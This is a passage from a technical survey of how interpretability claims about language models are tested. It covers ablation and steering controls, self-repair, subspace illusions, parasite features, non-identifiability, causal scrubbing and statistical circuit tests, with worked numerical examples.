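The features most closely aligned with the probe shifted its reading three times as much as those in the first row but flipped only half as many answers. The model still gave a valid True or False every time, so the flips didn't come from general damage. The contrast was weaker when the team chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and features aligned only with the probe flipped 8.5%.

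Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found something relevant. The third row shows that the probe can identify influential features if the researcher also considers how active they are. A feature may point in exactly the direction that the probe reads and still contribute little because it is rarely or only weakly active. The experiment covers one layer of one model.

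Other studies found that a model used information in fewer places than its activations suggested. In questions that take two steps of recall, *MicroLens* (2026) could read the intermediate answer at two tokens, but editing showed that the model used it at only one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a component that is active on most copula verbs, such as "is" and "was". The component usually affects the output when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", but not when the verb follows a personal pronoun. "Copula verbs" therefore describes the component's activity well but is too broad a description of when it affects the output.

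Switching off a feature can also have an effect too small to distinguish from that of switching off a random feature. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural reasoning, looked for features that carry the decision to "resist" or "follow". Switching off the "follow" feature in the model Qwen raised the rate of resisting by 1.8 percentage points more than switching off a random feature, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 4.2. This result is compatible with either no effect or a small one.

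*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports an intervention that had a clear effect, but in the opposite direction from what the explanation predicted. For a period during training, a small language model chose the wrong one of two names more often than chance. The researchers used a probe to find a direction that indicated whether a name had appeared before. If this direction caused the errors, removing it should have improved the model's choices. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290 when they removed the direction, and to 0.230 when they subtracted four times as much. Intervening on control directions made almost no difference. If the researchers had checked only whether removal had an effect, they would have counted this result as support for the explanation, even though it is evidence against it.

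### When steering along a probe fails

A failed attempt to steer is weaker evidence than these removals, because moving activations along a probe's direction can be a poor way to change the information the probe detects. Suppose one activation is a signal plus noise, and a second is a tenth of the same noise. The best probe subtracts ten times the second from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves the signal. The probe's direction is therefore (1, −10), but a change in the signal moves the activations along (1, 0). The cosine similarity between these directions is about 0.1, so steering along the probe's direction would mostly change the second activation, which contains only noise.

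If w is a probe's direction and C is the covariance matrix of the activations, the activations vary with the signal along Cw. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) steered models along both directions, which had a cosine similarity of 0.03 to 0.06. Steering along w did nothing. Steering along Cw changed the output steadily as the strength increased, but steering along random directions of the same size did not. A researcher who tried only w would have wrongly concluded that the models didn't use the information.

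Some reported gaps between reading and steering are hard to interpret. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a condition that was readable in Gemma's activations but couldn't be used to steer its output, and proposes causal control as a requirement for claims about mechanisms. This is sensible if researchers try more than one direction before they declare a failure. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) steered a Qwen model towards joy. Steering at the layer where a probe read joy best had almost no effect, while steering at several layers together had about 26 times as much. But this comparison changes both the number of layers and their location, so it doesn't show that the layer where the probe read joy best was a bad choice for steering.

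The gap is also not universal. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), it appeared for two behaviours and reversed for a third, possibly because of the data. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that two Llama models scored fairly well on both reading and causal influence, while Qwen3 14B often did well only on reading. Researchers therefore have to test causal influence in each case rather than infer it from the strength of the observational result. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that a feature with a stronger association with a behaviour need not have a larger effect on it. In *From Correlation to Cause*, GPT-2 features that responded more selectively to particular names tended to have less causal effect, with a correlation of −0.56.

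### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

"The model uses this feature" can mean that the behaviour fails without the feature (necessity) or that supplying the feature produces the behaviour (sufficiency). In either case, the effect should come from the information the explanation names, not from a general disturbance (specificity).

Ablation tests whether a model needs a feature. In *From Correlation to Cause*, GPT-2 had to choose between two names, as in the sentence about Mary and John. On average, its score for the right name was 3.73 higher than for the wrong one. Removing a feature for a particular name reduced this lead by about 0.7, but the model was still right on 98% of prompts with fifteen such features removed. The features contribute to the choice, but the explanation "GPT-2 needs these features to choose the name" is false. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model may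 have redundant pathways, so it can do without a feature it normally uses. Ablation can therefore disprove the claim that a model needs a feature, but not the claim that the model uses it.

Unless an ablation removes the information it targets, a lack of effect doesn't show whether the model uses that information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) drew no causal conclusion from the model's unchanged behaviour after an ablation at one layer, because a probe could still recover the relevant information almost perfectly.

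Steering tests whether activating a feature is sufficient to produce the behavior its explanation describes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) added a direction associated with a language to the activations of several models, and this reliably changed the language they wrote in. Removing the direction did not fully erase the output's language identity, so the direction is sufficient to change the language but not strictly necessary. If no reasonable steering strength shifts the output toward French, that counts against the explanation "this feature promotes French". Success is weaker evidence for the explanation, because the model may never activate the feature that strongly on its own.

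Showing that an intervention's effect depends on specific information requires comparing it with a similar intervention that lacks that information. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies this standard to prompts that contain a cue naming a wrong answer. The experimenter replaces the internal representation of one cue with that of another to test whether a later computation uses the cue. The test succeeds only if the output shifts towards the second cue more than it does under a matched intervention that carries no cue. Comparing effects across tasks also helps. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found five attention heads whose removal had more effect than removing random heads or others in the same layer, and the result held on new data. However, the evidence that the heads were specific to the task was not robust.

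| Test | False explanation that it can reject | False explanation that may still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation (necessity) | "The model can't work out the next year without this feature" | "The feature represents years", if removing it disrupts the model in some other way |
| Steering (sufficiency) | "Activating this feature makes the model write about years" | "The model normally uses this feature to write about years" |
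| Matched control (specificity) | "Removing this feature matters because it removes the year", if a random removal of the same size does as much harm | "The feature is only about years", if it also carries something that the test never varied |
| Interchange | "The model takes the year from this feature in this task" | "The model takes the year from this feature in every task" |

The interchange test is the hardest of the four to pass by accident, as the "legal language" example showed. But it can reject a correct explanation if the model also stores the year elsewhere, because those copies can outweigh the swapped value.

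These results apply only to the kinds of prompt the experimenter used. When *From Correlation to Cause* tested its name features with unfamiliar content, new names and reworded prompts, the features' effects on the answer weakened substantially, even where they were still active on the same names. An observational score on the new prompts would not have revealed the change.

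## When do interventions mislead?

An intervention puts the model into a state that it did not reach by itself. The model can behave differently in that state than it normally does, so the intervention can make a feature that the model never uses seem to control an answer, or hide the effect of a feature that it relies on.

### Activations outside their normal range

Swapping values between two normal activations can produce one that the model never computes. Suppose the activations for some class of inputs all lie within a distance of 1 from their centre, and two of them are at (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Copying the first number of one into the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.27 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, state the general condition. If u and v are the two activations, measured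 from the centre of a class with radius r, copying the first number of u into v leaves the normal region whenever

u₁² + v₂² > r²

They prove that this must happen eventually if the experimenter makes enough swaps, and that the same holds for most other shapes of region.

An unusual activation caused by an intervention is harmless if whatever is unusual about it has no effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that normal inputs do not. The resulting change in output is weak evidence of how the model usually works.

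A tester can check for this by comparing each altered activation a with a sample of normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (which rate a language model's answers), uses the Mahalanobis distance

D = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) )

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the normal activations. By default, it flags any activation with D above 2, and classifies it as pernicious if the intervention's effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output. Both thresholds need care. In a component with 768 dimensions, even a normal activation is typically about √768, or 28, from the mean, so it would be safer to set the threshold from the distances of normal activations that were not used to estimate μ and Σ. And a genuine effect would also be large, so "pernicious" here can only mean that the result needs another test.

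### Components that compensate for an ablation

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because other components may compensate for its removal. This is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers while a model recalled facts, and another attention layer then had a larger effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair by comparing a component's direct contribution to the correct token's score with the drop in that score after ablation. If an attention head adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, other components have made up about 0.3. If the score instead falls by 0.8, the ablation has also reduced later components' contributions by about 0.3, so the drop overstates the head's direct contribution.

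Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that other components already oppose a component before it is ablated, and that ablation only releases this opposition. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that the other components react to the damage. Ahmad et al. had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

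The researchers paired each statement x with a statement x′ that had the opposite truth value but was otherwise almost identical. If m is the midpoint of a neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on x′ minus its activation on x, then setting the neuron to v on x gives a "dose" of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 is the normal state, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the other statement.

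Standard ablations can fall almost anywhere on this scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −5 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong. On the false statement the dose is +5, so the ablation makes the signal for "false" five times as strong. Replacing the neuron's activation with its average is neutral over the whole dataset, but not for each pair.

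Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later units (neurons and other directions) contributed to the verdict at different doses. Between −1 and 1, a unit's contribution was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

For 68 of the 81 units, the slope γ was reliably different from zero. It was negative for 52 of them, which means they counteract the main neurons in the normal model and do so less as the signal weakens. A unit that switched on only in response to damage would instead show a flat line followed by a rise. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two new doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2's circuit for choosing between names, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes. The main experiment covers a single task, and the researchers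 chose units that promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the right answer's lead, and a later unit always subtracts a quarter of what the neuron adds. Ablating the neuron lowers the lead by 3. This measures how much the answer depends on the neuron overall, but understates the neuron's direct contribution of 4. A tester who wants the direct contribution should also record how later components change. Testing several intervention strengths within the normal range, set separately for each pair, avoids accidental reversals.

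### Redundant components

An intervention can also miss a component, even if nothing compensates for its loss, when another component is already enough to produce the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination. Ahmad and colleagues saw signs of something similar in the models with two main neurons. At low doses, changing both neurons together affected the later units more than the sum of the effects of changing each one separately, because the unchanged neuron kept carrying part of the signal when only one was changed.

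Ablating components in pairs would reveal cases where either of two components is enough for the answer, but 1,000 components make 499,500 pairs. It takes fewer tests to ablate the components already known to matter, then look for others whose removal now has more effect than before. Another option is to run the model on a prompt altered so that every copy of the information is wrong, then restore one component at a time to its value on the original prompt. If either of two components is enough, restoring just one should bring back the original answer.

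### The subspace illusion

A concept rarely takes up a whole layer, so researchers often use subspace patching, which swaps only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. In distributed alignment search (DAS), they find the direction by training it until the swap produces the answer that their explanation predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can produce the predicted answer along a direction that the model does not normally use.

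Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is the layer's contribution to the output, which is 0 on every normal input. Input A gives (1, 0) and input B gives (−1, 0). Copying either number, or both, from A into B does not change the output.

Now swap along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The rule for swapping along a direction is

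patched = b + [(a − b) · v] v

The difference a − b is (2, 0), its dot product with v is √2, and the rule adds (1, 1) to b. The result is (0, 1), so the layer now contributes 1. The inputs differ only in the first number, but projecting onto the diagonal transfers part of that difference to the second number, which never varies on its own.

Intervening on such a direction can change the output exactly as intervening on a real one would. Makelov and colleagues describe a network that turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is just x. The third number carries the real signal. Suppose the input is 3, and a tester replaces the activation's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with its value for an input of 7. The activation changes from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 7, just as it would if the tester had swapped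 the third number.

They found a similar case in GPT-2, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used DAS to search for a direction that carries the order of the two names, first in the feed-forward network of one layer and then in the residual stream just after it. Earlier work had found that this feed-forward network contributed little to the task. Each percentage is the amount by which a swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. Above 100%, the wrong name came out ahead on average.

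| Site | Whole activation | Learned direction | Learned direction without the part that has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

When the researchers removed the part of each direction that could not influence the output, most of the effect disappeared in the feed-forward network but remained in the residual stream. Further experiments supported the idea that the residual stream direction really does encode the order of the names.

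Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a direction the model uses may also have a part that later layers ignore, so having such a part doesn't make a direction an illusion. They also pointed out that explanations found by DAS still help to predict and control the model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats the dispute as one about what explanations are for. Wu and colleagues' first point seems right, because at least three quarters of the dimensions in that feed-forward network have no effect on its output, and almost any direction will partly lie in them. A direction should therefore be judged by how much of its effect survives without that part. The 46.7% is good evidence that a swap here can change the answer, but the −8% for the whole activation counts heavily against the claim that the model normally carries the order of the names here.

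Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the comparison with the whole activation into a general check. If Δ is the difference between the two activations and w is the gradient (how fast the output changes with each number), then to a first approximation

effect of the whole swap = w · Δ

effect along direction d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

In the two-dimensional example, Δ is (2, 0) and w is (0, 1), so the whole swap has an effect of 0 and the single direction has an effect of 1. The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole swap, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together push the output back. This can happen even if that direction does not isolate the concept more cleanly.

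They tested this in fourteen models, starting with the last activation before the output. Swapping that whole activation must have exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS with its usual training objective, which rewards larger effects, exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. Its median effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, so that DAS aimed for the true effect, the median gap fell to 3%.

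In six smaller models, standard DAS beat the whole swap at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect while the whole swap had no significant positive effect, though most of these DAS effects were small. SAE training doesn't reward effects on the output, but a tester who picks the feature with the largest effect from thousands may introduce a milder form of the same bias.

### Parasite features

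The subspace illusion relies on a direction that has no effect and another that never varies. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a swap can mislead without either, by linking two directions that the model uses for unrelated purposes.

Their first example is a rule that no competent model of English follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". A model has some direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another that makes the next verb singular or plural. The researchers trained a linear change of coordinates and swapped one of the new coordinates. The swap then has the form

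patched = b + [r · (s − b)] w

where s and b are the activations on the two inputs. It reads a difference along r and writes it along w. A pure rotation, which DAS normally uses, must read and write along the same direction, but a more general linear map can read gender and write verb number.

Suppose subjects of different genders are at least 2 apart along the gender direction, and subjects of the same gender are at most 0.1 apart. Suppose also that the verb becomes plural after a shift of 3 along the number direction. A map that doubles the gender difference will shift the activation along the number direction by at least 4 when the genders differ and by at most 0.2 when they match. The swap therefore gives the predicted verb every time, even though gender never determines verb number in the model. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever the two groups are far enough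 apart relative to the spread within each, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

In practice, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates reliably made gender control verb number in Pythia-1B. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar map made the topic of a sentence (food or entertainment) control whether the model called the sentence positive or negative. On average, the target label became 37 times more probable relative to the other label.

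Researchers had taken seriously the idea that a model might add 27 and 64 by computing a "carry" that raises the tens digit by one. If so, replacing this carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama, but a slightly more flexible map succeeded. Sutter and colleagues then trained this map to make the same carry signal change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. A carry that changes a sum by 7 has no role in addition, so the map's success with 10 is poor evidence that the model has the proposed variable.

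Ablation supported the same conclusion. Removing the two dimensions lowered Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.1% on average. The researchers acknowledge that compensation could hide some of the effect. They also mapped the model's output for every position in the two dimensions. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, both groups lay in a region where the output stayed the same, and they differed along one diagonal while the output changed along the other. These results don't rule out a carry variable, since Llama could represent one non-linearly.

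These results weaken a common test in causal abstraction, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if corresponding swaps change both in the same way. A faithful explanation must pass this test, but passing doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful, even with linear maps. Earlier work had shown that unrestricted non-linear maps allow any network to pass as an implementation of any algorithm.

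Some of the other checks would miss a parasite feature. The direction that changes the output may be active on ordinary inputs, so the patched activation may not look unusual. Swapping the whole activation should expose the problem in the gender example, because a competent model would still choose a singular verb. Swapping is less useful for the carry, because the whole activation may also contain the other sum's answer. Sutter and colleagues speculate that an SAE could merge two unrelated directions into one feature. This is possible because an SAE reads each feature with its encoder and writes it with its decoder, and these can point in different directions.

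### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even without these errors, the tests may not single out one explanation, a problem called non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues studied it in networks small enough to check nearly every candidate. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. They also started from two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons with perfect interchange scores, including at least one for each algorithm.

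Interventions can mislead partly because the same activations can support different labels. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is true, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron represents "at least one input is true" with a cut-off of 0.5 and "both inputs are true" with a cut-off of 1.5. Either label may fit into a complete account of the network.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These are toy networks, and nobody has counted the explanations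 for a language model in this way. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to explain why.

Preferring the simplest explanation didn't leave a unique answer in their experiments, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to call an explanation false. If many explanations fit because the method allows too many, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the kinds of explanation it can return. If they fit because the network has several sufficient pathways, the paper recommends more targeted interventions. For automated explanations, this suggests writing down at least one rival explanation and looking for a swap on which the two predict different answers.

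### Which claims an experiment supports

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's levels (association, intervention and counterfactual). In this scheme, a successful swap shows only that the change affects the answer on the tested prompts, which is true even of a parasite feature. The mistake is to conclude that the model normally produces its answer this way.

Even evidence at the right level may fit several explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the test prompts, results on those prompts cannot show which of the two a feature represents.

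An experimenter can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. The view that counterfactual claims about a particular prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision therefore seems too pessimistic in one respect. It is harder to show that the change altered only the concept that the explanation names.

The variable-specific control that *What Would Falsify It?* requires addresses that difficulty more directly. If I is the intervention on the variable, and I₀ is the matched one without the variable's identity, then

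specificity = effect(I) − effect(I₀)

The control depends on the kind of evidence:

| Evidence that the model uses a variable | Control |
|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | Other components of the same kind, in the same layer and of similar general importance |
| Moving activations from one run to another changes the output | Activations from a run with a different value of the variable, and from a neutral run |
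| A direction predicts the variable on new data | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

The study's experiments show why a random direction is too weak a control. When the prompt included a remark that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, three models gave that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. The study tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used the remark. In the most promising test, a direction predicted, with an R² of 0.95, which answer the expert had named, and intervening on it had more effect than intervening on a matched random direction in all three seeds. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which answer the remark named.

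The study also recommends measuring how far each intervention moves the activations, because directions of equal length can produce changes of different sizes. A fourth model passed the specificity test on one measure, but the real and control interventions had moved its activations by different amounts, so the result is ambiguous. Failing a control means only that this experiment has not established that the model uses the variable; the model may still use it.

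The two approaches complement each other. Pearl's levels determine what kind of claim an experiment could support, and the variable-specific control tests whether it supports that claim for the variable in question. But a parasite feature would probably pass both, because its effect does depend on the subject's gender, and a map trained on scrambled genders would have no consistent difference to read. *What Would Falsify It?* acknowledges that passing its control is necessary but not sufficient. To catch a parasite, the tester has to keep the variable and change the predicted effect, as Sutter and colleagues did when they made a carry change the sum by 7.

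## How are explanations of whole circuits tested?

An explanation of a circuit describes how several components work together, and it can be wrong even if the label of every component is right. Suppose a model reads three numbers and answers "yes" or "no". One component is active when the first number is above 3, another is active when the second number is above 3, and interchange tests have confirmed both labels. We still wouldn't know how the model combines the two signals, or whether its answer comes from these components or from others that carry the same information. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask for separate tests of the dependencies between the features in a proposed circuit.

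Simple ablation is a poor way to test explanations of whole circuits. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that it suits claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each one processes.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test a whole explanation at once. Any explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a component represents only whether the first number is above 3, replacing its activation for 5 with its activation for 8 should not affect the model's performance. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the explanation allows, all in the same run, and measures how much performance drops.

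The tester has to write the explanation as a graph, I, of the computation that the model supposedly performs. A larger graph, G, shows the model's real computation, and a mapping links each node of I to a node of G. Any part of G without a counterpart in I is supposed to be irrelevant to the task.

Redwood's toy example is a network like the one above. Component A supposedly represents whether the first number is above 3, B whether the second is, and D whether either is. The third number and component C supposedly don't matter. One run of the test goes as follows:

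1. Choose a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7). The right answer is "yes".
2. Start from the output, which depends on D. Choose another input for which D should have the same meaning, say (8, 0, 4).
3. For (8, 0, 4), A should mean "yes" and B should mean "no". Choose a new input for A from all those whose first number is above 3, say (5, 1, 2). Choose a separate one for B from those whose second number is not, say (9, 3, 6).
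4. A supposedly reads only the first number, so give it the 5 from (5, 1, 2) and take its other two numbers from a random input. Treat B in the same way, keeping only the second number.
5. Compute C on a random input.
6. Let the model compute D and its answer from this mixture, and compare the answer with the right one for (5, 6, 7).

If the explanation is correct, the model still answers "yes", even though parts of the computation came from five different inputs. The tester repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are.

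Saying that a component "doesn't matter" for a task usually means that its activations carry no information about the task. Later layers may still rely on those activations having their normal spread, so Redwood replaces them with activations from other inputs instead of zeros or averages. This resampling keeps the spread and removes only the connection to the current input. It can also reveal components that self-repair would hide. Redwood gives the hypothetical example of a model that has learned to use a backup module whenever its usual one outputs zero. Setting the usual module to zero does little harm because the backup takes over, but giving it an activation from the wrong input makes the model perform worse.

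### Loss recovered, with an example

The score compares the loss after the exchanges with two reference points:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal loss, and L_random is its loss when the tester shuffles the correct answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means that the exchanges did not change the average loss, while 0% means that the model did no better than if its answers had nothing to do with the inputs.

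Suppose that the toy model is always right, and that the first and second numbers are each above 3 half the time, independently. Take the share of wrong answers as the loss. L_model is then 0. The right answer is "yes" three-quarters of the time, so after shuffling, the model's answer is wrong with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 0.375. These are the results for four explanations:

| Explanation | Wrong answers after scrubbing | Loss recovered |
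|---|---|---|
| A and B have the labels above, and D means "either" | 0 | 100% |
| Only A matters | 0.25 | 33% |
| A and B have the labels above, and D means "both" | 0.333 | 11% |
| D somehow represents the right answer | 0 | 100% |

The explanation with "both" has the right labels for A and B, yet it does worst. "Both" is false for three-quarters of inputs, and the test may exchange any of these for any other in the same group. Two-thirds of them have the answer "yes" and a third have the answer "no", so an exchange produces the wrong answer with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/9. Across all inputs, the answer is therefore wrong a third of the time (3/4 × 4/9). In this example, the model's outputs alone would be enough to rule out "both", but in a real model the mistake may concern an intermediate step that can't be seen in the output.

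Redwood applied the method to a small model that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the explanation, three attention heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. The explanation recovered 88% of the loss when it also specified how the first two heads got their information, 84% when it specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when it specified this for all three. A single run of the most detailed version combined up to 51 inputs. Chan and colleagues, who describe the same experiments, note that the loss recovered didn't always match their sense of how well they understood the model.

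The researchers also tested the standard account of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. For example, a model may complete "Durs" with "ley" because "Dursley" came earlier. In this account, an early attention head records which token came before each position, and a later head uses that record to find what followed the current token last time. The account recovered only 35% of the loss. The figure rose to 86% when the researchers let the later head compare three consecutive tokens, added more routes for information, and treated three other heads as a special case. Part of this rise was expected, because most of the changes weaken the explanation: every extra route rules out some exchanges.

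### What a high score leaves open

The last explanation in the table, that D somehow represents the right answer, would get 100% for any model that is always right, however it works. The explanation doesn't cover what happens before D, so the test only exchanges whole inputs that have the same answer. More specific explanations allow more exchanges and therefore tend to score lower. If a filter ranked circuit explanations by loss recovered alone, it would favour the least specific ones. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix accepts this limitation: the method only checks the predictions of a hypothesis and has no built-in preference for specific ones. Explanations can be compared fairly only if they are about equally detailed.

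A specific explanation can also pass when it is false. If the first and third numbers in the data were always equal, the explanation "A represents whether the third number is above 3" would pass even if A represented whether the first number is above 3.

False claims can improve performance. The appendix describes a game in which the model has to guess a bit it can't compute. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so the model answers "I don't know", which earns nothing. If the modes are equally common, the model averages 0.25 points per question. Suppose someone falsely claims that the model gives the right answer in hard mode. When the right answer to a hard question is 1, the test may then substitute any input for which the model's answer is supposedly 1. Half of these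 are easy questions on which the model guessed 1, so it now earns 10 points on half of the hard questions. The average rises to about 2.6. A gain like this could offset the loss caused by another mistake in the same explanation.

Because the score compares average losses, the scrubbed model could also make quite different mistakes from the original and still score well. Redwood chose averages because matching every individual answer would require explaining the model's random errors as well as its successes.

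To fix this, Redwood proposes letting an opponent add details to the explanation. If an addition changes the score considerably, the explanation is missing something important. This would expose the false claim about hard mode, but the researchers couldn't say how to combine two explanations that divide the model into incompatible parts. They also hadn't settled on a way to reward explanations for being specific.

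One author later wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." An explanation that scores 50% might be mostly right or too incomplete to be useful. The same author suggested checking whether an explanation helps with some further task, such as finding inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. Redwood stopped doing interpretability research a few months after this work, partly because of the poor scores. Another researcher replied that explanations of toy models that do modular arithmetic had scored well on the same test. This fits a pattern in which the method confirms complete explanations of very small models and finds gaps in most others. Another obstacle is the computation required, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

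### Causal abstraction

In causal scrubbing, the tester mostly makes changes that should not affect the model's answer. In causal abstraction, the tester makes changes that should affect the answer and checks whether the model responds as a simple program does.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed program adds the first two numbers to get S, then adds the third. The tester suspects that one hidden unit, L, holds S.

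1. Run the program on [1, 3, 5]. S is 4 and the answer is 9.
2. Run it on [4, 5, 6]. S is 9 and the answer is 15.
3. Run it on [1, 3, 5] again, but set S to 9. The answer is now 9 + 5, or 14.
4. Do the same in the network, by running it on [1, 3, 5] with L set to its value for [4, 5, 6]. If L holds S, the network should also answer 14.

The score is again interchange intervention accuracy. If L held the sum of the last two numbers instead, the network would still add correctly, but the same swap would give 1 + 11, or 12.

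Some pairs of inputs can't distinguish the two accounts. With [2, 5, 6] in place of [4, 5, 6], for example, both predict 12. For a base input [a, b, c] and a source input [a′, b′, c′], the accounts predict a′ + b′ + c and a + b′ + c′, which are equal whenever a′ − a = c′ − c.

Vague explanations can pass this test too. "The network adds the three numbers" is a program with no intermediate steps, so the only possible swap replaces the whole input, and any network that adds correctly passes. A detailed program is harder to match by accident, but the tester has to decide which parts of the network correspond to which variables, and a large model has an enormous number of possible matches. Stanford's researchers used probes and similar methods to narrow them down, so a failed test may only mean that the tester looked in the wrong place. A very flexible search, on the other hand, can produce parasite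 features that pass the test without being part of the model's normal computation.

Swapping one variable at a time leaves the rest of the computation intact, including any components the explanation omits. Causal scrubbing randomises those components, so it is better at detecting omissions. Swaps that should change the answer are better at showing that a component carries a particular value.

### Statistical tests of circuits

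Many published circuits are claims about which connections (edges) matter, with only an informal account of what the connections carry. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals for such circuits into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit on its own and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
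- Independence: once the experimenter removes the circuit, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: no edge should be superfluous. To test an edge, the experimenter compares the effect of removing it with the effect of removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

They tested two circuits that researchers had built into small models and four that others had discovered. Two of the discovered circuits are from GPT-2, the one that chooses between Mary and John and one that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The other two, for induction and for variable names in Python documentation, are from toy models.

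| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The later-year circuit did just as well without about half of its edges, and the Mary and John circuit could lose about 20%. But both matched the full model better than random circuits 90% as large as the model. The induction circuit came closest to the ideal in these tests, even though its standard explanation did badly in causal scrubbing. These results are compatible because Shi and colleagues tested whether the circuit contained the right edges, not whether anyone had correctly described the information those edges carry.

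Another of their results is a reason not to judge a circuit by the damage removing it causes. For both GPT-2 circuits, removing the circuit did more harm than removing the whole model when the experimenters replaced the missing activations with ones from a slightly altered prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros.

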